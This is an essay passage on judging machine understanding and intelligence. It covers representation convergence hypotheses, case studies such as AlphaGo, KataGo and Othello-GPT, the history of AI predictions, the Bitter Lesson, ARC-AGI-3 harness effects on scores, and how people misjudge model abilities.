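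In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn that evaluators can overlook something unrelated to a capacity, such as the format of the task, that keeps a model from showing what it can do. They call this mistake "auxiliary oversight" and distinguish it from "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a method because people don't use it. To attribute a failure to the task, an evaluator has to change the task while still testing the same concept, and see the model succeed.

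Consistency does not guarantee understanding either, because a model can apply a concept consistently and still have it wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on 491 concepts by asking each model to produce an answer and then judge it. For example, Gemini 2.5 listed several attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, then answered that the line did not have all of them. Models whose judgments matched their own answers more often also repeated more mistakes from a collection that doctors had checked. A consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake, after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. However, the comparison rests on only ten models, and within any one model consistency did not predict which concepts would go wrong.

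### One representation or many

If there were one best way to represent the world, researchers could judge a model by how close it came to that representation. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models converge toward such a representation as they improve, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

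Their main evidence compares neighbours. Give one model a set of n pictures and another the n matching captions. For each item i, list the k items that each model places closest to it, A(i) and B(i). The score is the average overlap:

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

If a vision model places a photograph of a beagle nearest to other dogs, and a language model does the same with its caption, the overlap is large. The measure depends only on which items each model treats as similar, not on the numbers it uses to represent them. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models. But the highest score was about 0.16, and they asked whether that was strong agreement with some noise, or weak agreement. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,000 items and ten neighbours.

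Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity because they are larger. To correct for this, they compared the real score with scores from shuffled pairs, in which pictures no longer matched their captions. After this correction, the growing similarity in overall shape largely disappeared. The networks were still similar in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

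In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues questioned the correction itself in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Researchers often compare many layers of two models and keep the best match. Shi and colleagues show that correcting for this selection can remove the trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question. For now, local agreement is the better-supported part of the hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus on what the models converge to.

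Agreement also wouldn't show that the models had found the truth. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since the similarity may partly reflect correlations that the models share by accident. The earlier cases partly support this objection. Ilyas and colleagues found that different image classifiers learn the same fragile patterns, and several leading Go programs misjudge the same rings.

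Akarsh Kumar and colleagues propose a nearly opposite hypothesis in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They suspect that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces (fractured) and things that should be independent affect each other (entangled).

Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture, so that they could also show what each neuron does as a picture. Some of the networks came from a website where visitors had bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same images, and these worked differently inside. In the bred network for a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained network distorted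 the picture haphazardly.

This shows that a network can produce a perfect output by a disorderly route. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that researchers can't see such disorder in outputs on ordinary data, but can see it when they intervene. However, training a network to draw only one picture does little to make it learn that mouths open, and it is uncertain how far the result applies to large models trained on millions of examples.

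The two hypotheses conflict less than their names suggest, because one concerns what models treat as similar and the other concerns how they compute. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles, so comparing neighbours could show that they agree even though they add in different ways. Yuan and Søgaard found similar board features in seven language models, but research on individual neurons in Othello-GPT shows that it uses separate rules for similar captures in different places. Those rules look fractured, unless someone finds a short formula behind them. Researchers haven't tested either hypothesis much on systems that act. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), they have barely explored convergence in models that predict the effects of actions.

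### The seven cases compared

The table applies the four opening questions to one system from each case. "Untested" means there is no known test of that system.

| System | Succeeds on new cases | Known compact route | Resists targeted attack | People can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (move 37) | Yes | None known | Untested, though Lee's move 78 exposed a weakness | Partly; the cause of later changes in play is unclear |
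| AlphaZero (chess) | Yes | Partly; human concepts are readable, but their use is unproven | Untested | Probably; four grandmasters improved, with no control group |
| KataGo | Yes, in ordinary games | None known | No, even after repairs | Partly |
| Horse detector | Yes, on similar photographs | Partly; four strategies known | No | Untested |
| Modular adder | Yes, with 113 numbers | Yes | Little room for one; all 12,769 questions can be checked | Yes |
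| Othello-GPT (random games) | Yes | Partly; board found, with many local rules | Untested | Untested |
| Model behind the unit distance proof | Yes, on this problem | Untested; only its proof is known | Untested; the proof passed expert checks | Yes |

Every system, including the horse detector, succeeds on new but ordinary cases, so the first column does little to distinguish them. The results would be different with harder cases. The Manhattan models, for example, gave good directions except when the route required a detour.

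The second and fourth columns are less closely related than one might expect, because a result can be clear even when the route to it is opaque. Mathematicians learned from the unit distance proof without knowing how the model found it, and the grandmasters apparently learned from AlphaZero although the later half of its network remains mostly unexplained. Conversely, a researcher might decode a procedure that is too long or delicate for anyone to use in their head.

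Only KataGo has been tested against a long series of programs trained to beat it, and it failed. The horse detector failed a much simpler test. Nobody knows how well a determined attacker would do against four of the seven systems. KataGo also looked safe before anyone tried to attack it, so the lack of such tests is a reason for caution about AlphaZero and Othello-GPT, though not evidence against them.

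The row for the proof should be read differently from the others. If an attacker found that the model fails on slightly altered problems, the proof would still be correct. In a game, the program has to judge each new position itself, and a flaw in its judgement can make it lose. The model's understanding therefore matters more when people rely on the model to keep producing good results than when they use a result they can check.

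### When "understanding or pattern use" is a real choice

The modular adder's method can truthfully be called both pattern use and a compact grasp of the structure of modular addition. The two descriptions apply to the same calculation at different levels, and Williams and colleagues argue that neither level has to be the only correct one.

It is also a poor choice for a language model that has both a sound circuit for syllogisms and mechanisms that override it, because the answer depends on which of them controls the output for a given question.

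The choice matters when two routes lead to different answers for the same input, as with the Ferrari that carried a copyright tag or a closed ring in Go. In both cases researchers could test the system and see which answer it gave, without first agreeing on a definition of understanding.

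## How well people have judged what intelligence requires

The argument from surprising machines concludes that people's intuitions about intelligence deserve less trust. To assess that, we need the overall record of those intuitions, including the ones people don't retell. People have recorded predictions about thinking machines for more than seventy years, and they have been wrong in both directions.

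### Judgement in Go and thought in chess

In *The Mystery of Go* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good expected Go to be even harder to program than chess, because its principles are more qualitative and "depend more on judgment". He noted that an experienced player often can't explain convincingly to a beginner why one move is better than another. A programmer would therefore have to formalise the principles of good strategy or "design a learning programme".

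Good's judgement has held up well, though it can look like an underestimate of machines. Computers overtook the best chess players in 1997 and the best Go players 19 years later. For decades most Go programmers tried to formalise the principles of good play, and in 1998 strong human players could still beat the best programs after giving them a head start of 25 to 30 stones. AlphaGo, the program that overtook the best players, was a learning program. Good had also said that a computer could play well if someone expressed a player's qualitative judgements in exact numbers, which is roughly what AlphaGo's value network does.

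People were much worse at predicting dates. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose search method had greatly improved Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years, and it took less than two. Hassabis says AlphaGo won a decade earlier than many experts thought possible. But someone who correctly thinks a task requires judgement can still misjudge how soon a machine will have it, so a wrong date is weak evidence against their intuition about what the task requires.

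In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, not just skill at chess, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996 and a match the following year. After the 1996 game, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

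Hofstadter was right to revise his view of chess rather than his view of machines, though critics call this moving the goalposts. Deep Blue showed that chess at that level doesn't require general intelligence, but its victory was little evidence about other tasks, and he went on thinking that machines were far from real thought. In 2022 he still described the language model GPT-3 as clueless. He had changed his mind by the following year, when he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. By then he had seen machines do many different things, which is better evidence about machine thought than one victory at chess.

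### Promises that came too early

The founders of AI research mostly erred in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Chess took almost forty years, and so did the theorem if we count a program's 1996 proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

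In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, David Levy recalls that in 1968, when he was Scottish chess champion, he bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The people he bet against included the AI researcher John McCarthy. Levy won, and also won another bet for a further five years. He later predicted that 1997 would be the first year a program beat a reigning world champion in a match. By his own account, he was less successful with Go.

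Levy named 1997 in an article about when "brute force programs" would beat Kasparov. He seems to have been estimating how fast search would improve, which doesn't require an opinion about what mental abilities chess requires. Simon and Newell had seen a program do one thing that takes intelligence in people, and they expected programs to do the rest soon.

### Laundry and left turns

Computers did not gain abilities in the order people expected. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers are comparatively easy to bring to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to us because evolution has been improving them for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and takes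 noticeable effort. People who judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels will therefore tend to mispredict which abilities computers will gain first.

People have both overestimated and underestimated how hard it is to automate driving. The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in 2004 that a left turn across oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to write down the rules. Six years later, Google revealed that its cars were driving themselves on public roads. Elon Musk said in late 2015 that full autonomy was about two years away, but the first driverless taxi service open to the public didn't start until October 2020, when Waymo launched it in a small area of the Phoenix suburbs.

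The paradox is still visible in 2026. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November test in which nine leading language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and earned full marks for playing a toy piano and using an abacus. Every model earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher trials. Grasping was the main difficulty, and in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms.

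The controls probably explain some of this. Laurente-Ticong also reports an experiment in which Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with better software, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Systems designed for robots can also do much better on narrow jobs. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

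These results are mostly consistent with Moravec's observation, but a simpler explanation fits them as well as his does. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and no comparable data exists on how objects feel to the touch, such as a wet shirt. If lack of data is what limits robots, they could improve quickly once companies have recorded enough handling of objects, however long evolution took to develop the same skills.

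### The Bitter Lesson

Researchers have also had to guess which methods would work, and in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that they have repeatedly guessed wrong in the same way. He says that researchers often try to build their own knowledge into programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress later levels off. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that applies far more computation to two general methods, search and learning.

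His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but too slowly for anyone to notice during a single research project. Suppose its price halves every two years. Over a three-year project, the amount of computation the same money buys grows less than threefold, so hand-written knowledge that helps as much as a tenfold increase in computation looks like the better choice. But the same money buys more than ten times as much computation after seven years, and about a thousand times as much after twenty. The hand-written knowledge still helps no more than the tenfold increase would, and may help less if it makes the program harder to scale.

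Sutton gives four cases. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess, to the dismay of most researchers, who had been trying to use human understanding of the game. In a 1970s competition, statistical methods for recognising speech beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with neural networks. In Go, faster computers improved search and self-play but did almost nothing for the early programs built on expert knowledge. A later version of AlphaGo adds to Sutton's evidence. It trained without any human games and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player.

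One objection is that people still build their knowledge into models. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances, which are human ideas about pictures, such as the idea that a cat is a cat wherever it appears. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this point in a reply within a week, and added that people also design the architecture and collect the data. Such choices matter, as the limit on earlier positions did in the orbit experiments. But the transformer without that limit predicted orbits better, as Sutton would expect.

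DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson that general methods keep outperforming the alternatives, but asks for what range of problems it holds. Go is almost ideal for these methods because a program can play millions of games and use the rules to determine who won each one. A robot learning to fold laundry has no such supply of scored attempts.

Hand-built knowledge can still be efficient. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using built-in detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger don't want the field to give up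 neural networks, and their result doesn't contradict Sutton, who agrees that built-in knowledge helps at first. It would contradict him only if the program kept its advantage as computation got cheaper.

Sutton discredits the intuition that programs should work the way researchers think their own minds work. Whether a task requires a certain kind of knowledge is a separate question. Nobody built the idea of king safety into AlphaZero, but its network developed an internal pattern that tracks it. Sutton's cases show that programs often do better when they learn such knowledge than when researchers build it in, but they don't rule out that the knowledge is necessary.

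### Puzzles built on a theory of intelligence

The ARC puzzles are a better test of people's judgement about intelligence than chess and Go, which existed long before anyone used them to test machines. François Chollet designed the first ARC puzzles in 2019 from an explicit theory. He held that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a program that has practised a task a million times shows little intelligence. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* distinguishes the first two versions, which measure reasoning about fixed puzzles, from ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by playing it.

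Language models did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI for about five years, but scores on the next two versions rose much sooner after their release. Leading language models scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025. When ARC-AGI-3 came out a year later, the best model scored about 0.5% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026.

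In September the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games. Each used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning.

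| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. What the model can remember between moves matters much more, so low scores on this test were partly a result of forgetting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar finding for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed the conversation. The original score therefore wasn't enough to conclude that the model couldn't work out unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize nevertheless keeps the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and believes that a future AGI (artificial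 general intelligence) should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

Comparing scores from different harnesses also made the progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement. TNW admits it made the same mistake in its own coverage.

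GPT-6.2 Astra reached the latest score, 100%, in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). This is a tenth of a point above the September result if the model used the Provider Adapter harness, but it would be a major advance with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's researchers also expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. They tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize reports that once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

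People are still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at a game at the rate ARC Prize paid its participants, before bonuses. But Chollet's theory is about how much experience a learner needs, and by that measure Astra did better than most people.

ARC Prize leans towards the view that this shows Astra has what the theory describes, rather than that it refutes the theory. It reports that Astra turned the games into compact rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and plans. With the Standard harness, the model retains only these notes, so they must contain whatever it later uses from earlier moves. They are therefore better evidence than an explanation written after the fact, such as Claude's account of how it adds.

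But the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games are deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. TNW reports that its co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that they don't yet have the evidence to call it AGI. On OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the result a "meaningful step change". Both assessments can be right, since the model learns ARC's games faster than most people but still can't load a washing machine. The result contradicted the prediction about the number of actions, but not the idea that quick learning in unfamiliar settings is part of intelligence.

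### Forecasts with numbers attached

Quotations from famous people are a poor sample of predictions, because people tend to remember only the striking ones. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by collecting probabilities before the outcome is known. In its 2022 tournament, it asked experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. As Hassabis notes, a version of Google's Gemini performed at gold-medal level in 2025.

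Both groups also underestimated progress on several other benchmarks in the tournament. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

This is good evidence that recent forecasters are biased in one direction, perhaps because they know about Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions and are overcorrecting. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the questions were independent, because the same improvements in language models raised most of the scores together. Forecasters also had to predict when scores would rise, so they could get every date wrong without misjudging what Olympiad problems require.

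### What people infer from one answer

Most people form their opinion of a model by asking it something and seeing how it does. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them the model's answer to another question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

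For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's minds about whether it could answer the other. When people did change their minds, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Given one pair in which a belief changed and one in which it didn't, it identified the pair with the change 81% of the time. Wrong answers influenced people more than right ones. Someone who sees a model fail an easy question about colours is likely to doubt that it can do chemistry, but a correct answer to the same question changes little.

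These habits make sense for judging people, but models' abilities are distributed differently. Llama-2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked which positions some football players had swapped, but got an almost identically worded question wrong. In both cases, participants who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

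A more capable model can do worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, and its user notices this and asks it only arithmetic questions, so all its answers are right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is taught before multivariable. Its user reasonably assumes it can do all three and asks equal numbers of questions about each, so a third of the answers are wrong.

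Vafa and colleagues measured how well eight models matched people's expectations with the score

ℓ = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's confidence that it will, and α is how much more a misplaced trust costs than a missed opportunity. They averaged this and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1. When both errors cost the same, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, at 0.569. When users should trust a model only if they are 99% sure of it, GPT-4 had the worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

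The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is tiny. With such a large α, the score is close to the average doubt, 1 − b, about questions the model gets wrong, so people gave both models a chance of roughly 60% on questions they were going to fail. Overconfidence was large for every model and only slightly larger for GPT-4. The values of b came from the small language model that imitates people's judgements, and participants didn't know which model they were judging. All eight models are now old, and people may have since learned where models tend to fail.

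Fluent text adds to the problem. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning parts of the user's sentences into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured a similar effect in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025). Longer explanations made participants more confident that a language model's answers were correct, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

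People intuitively give machines too much credit for fluent text. This is understandable, because until recently only someone who knew something about a subject could write several clear paragraphs on it.

### How far a surprise should move a belief

A machine that succeeds without a certain faculty refutes the claim that the task needs it. To get from there to a general distrust of such claims, we have to ask how likely the surprise would have been if the claims were mostly reliable. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

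new odds = old odds × P(surprise | claims unreliable) / P(surprise | claims reliable)

A single surprise can be strong evidence that people misjudge what intelligence requires. Suppose that claims of the form "this task requires that faculty" are either unreliable, with half of them false, or fairly reliable, with a tenth false, and that we consider these two possibilities equally likely. We then draw one claim at random from all those that people have made and find that it is false, because a machine does the task without the faculty. This finding is five times as likely if the claims are unreliable (0.5/0.1), so the odds become 5 to 1 and our belief that they are unreliable rises from 50% to 83%.

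But we didn't find the example of AlphaGo's 37th move by picking a claim at random. Suppose people have made 50 such claims, and that a failed one always becomes famous while the others are forgotten. Hearing about a failure then shows only that at least one claim failed. That is practically certain if the claims are unreliable. If they are reliable, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the probability is still 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.005, and our belief that the claims are unreliable rises from 50% to 50.1%.

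Piling up examples doesn't solve this. The next table shows what seven failures would be worth under different assumptions, again starting from even odds.

| What we know | Odds that the claims are unreliable |
|---|---|
| We drew seven claims at random and all had failed | 78,125 to 1 |
| At least seven of 50 claims failed | 4.4 to 1 |
| At least seven of 100 claims failed | 1.1 to 1 |
| Exactly seven of 50 claims failed, and the other 43 are true | 1 to 1.2 million |

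In the last row, the same seven failures are very strong evidence that the claims are mostly reliable. Someone who remembers only the surprises will assume that the first row applies, when any of the others might.

This simplifies the real record. Chess and Go fell to related methods, so they shouldn't count as two independent draws. Nobody can know that the other 43 claims are true either. A machine can refute a claim that a task needs some faculty, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. The right program may yet refute many claims that look safe today, so the last row overstates the accuracy of human intuition. Selective memory biases the record in the other direction, because Simon's promises are better remembered than Levy's winning bets.

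### Which intuitions survive

The intuition with the worst record is that abilities which go together in people must go together in machines. Hofstadter relied on it when he expected a champion chess program to have general intelligence, as did Simon and Newell when they expected a program that did logic to be followed soon by one that could do everything else. The participants who trusted a model with arithmetic because it had done economics made the same mistake. The intuition leads people to both overestimate and underestimate machines. Selective memory is unlikely to explain its failures, because they occurred in many separate settings and the cases in the study of 18,972 judgements weren't chosen for being surprising.

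The belief that a machine can't do what experts can't explain has also proved wrong. Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write down the rules for a left turn, but programs later learned to drive from examples without them. Good avoided this mistake in 1965 by allowing for a program that could learn. How hard a task feels to people is also a poor guide to what a machine can do, as the laundry example shows.

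Other intuitions have held up better than their reputation suggests. Go programs improved greatly once they could learn something like judgement, which supports the view that playing well requires it. The view that intelligence involves learning quickly in new situations still stands after ARC-AGI-3, although quick learning no longer separates people from machines in games of that kind. The experts who believed Erdős's conjecture were wrong about geometry, but that is little evidence of how well they understood minds. It is still unclear whether mathematical research requires understanding, because the answer depends on the criterion for understanding and on what happened inside a model that nobody outside OpenAI has examined.
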